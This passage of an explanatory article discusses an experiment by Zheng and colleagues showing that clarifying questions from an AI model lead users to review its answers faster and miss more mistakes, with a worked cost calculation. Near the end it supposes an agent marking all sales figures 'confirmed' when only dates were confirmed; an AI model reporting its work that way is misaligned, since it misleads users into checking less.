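None of this would show up in a satisfaction survey. Participants rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and few thought answering them took much extra effort. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ clearly between the groups.

### Do questions make people think?

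Zheng and colleagues' results count against the idea that a question like the one about installation reminds people to look closely at that part of the answer. They had considered this possibility before the experiment.

The experiment provides less evidence on whether questions make people think more carefully about what they want. It timed participants only after the answer arrived, which left out any thinking they did while replying. Someone who spent half a minute weighing a cheap lock against a reliable installer may have needed less time later because they had already made part of the decision. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the topic could explain some of the faster reviewing, though it doesn't easily explain why more mistakes got through.

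Other kinds of question seem to improve checking. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged flawed claims better when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions, and in Ghosh and colleagues' study, questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance. These questions direct attention to the AI's reasoning. But a user can answer "Would you rather install it yourself?" by thinking only about their own wishes, without considering whether the assistant will get the delivery date right.

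The quality of the questions matters too. Zheng and colleagues summarise earlier research on search systems, which found that good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore further and improved their searches, while poor ones hindered them. For their own experiment, they generated three candidates for each question and used the one that two researchers rated highest, so their results describe good questions. Poor questions would probably take more effort to answer and satisfy people less, and might even leave them more suspicious of the result.

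The answers in the experiment were only about 200 words long, and nobody had to live in the apartment. People may check more carefully when their own money is at stake, or less carefully when an agent hands them a 20-page report. The experiment also left out factual errors, because in a pilot with 21 people only one found the factual error, while six found the broken requirement.

### Adding the missing cost

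The decision rule for asking can include less careful checking. Suppose the agent's summary has a 20% chance of containing some mistake unrelated to the quarter, such as returned orders in the totals, and the mistake would waste 30 minutes if the manager missed it. If a question about the quarter makes the manager 13 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty summary, as in the experiment, the extra expected loss is

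0.2 × 0.13 × 30 = 0.78 minutes.

The two-minute question then takes nearly 2.8 minutes, but participants who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds (0.77 minutes) less on reviewing and deciding. In this example, the time saved almost exactly offsets the extra time, so the agent should ignore both when deciding whether to ask.

The balance changes when a missed mistake takes a long time to correct. If correcting the wrong totals would take ten hours, the extra loss is 0.2 × 0.13 × 600 = 15.6 minutes, while the manager still saves less than a minute. A question about the quarter could still be worth asking, but the agent would also have to address the checking. The 13 points are a rough figure here, because some of the rise came from answers that fitted people's preferences better, and the manager may behave differently from a paid participant.

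Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run additional checks on the parts of a result that the user has just discussed, since people seem to examine those parts least. An agent could also tell the user what the exchange didn't settle. For example, "I used the fiscal quarter, as you said, but I haven't confirmed whether the totals include returned orders" gives the manager something specific to check. If the agent instead marked all the sales figures as "confirmed", the manager might check less, despite having confirmed only the dates.
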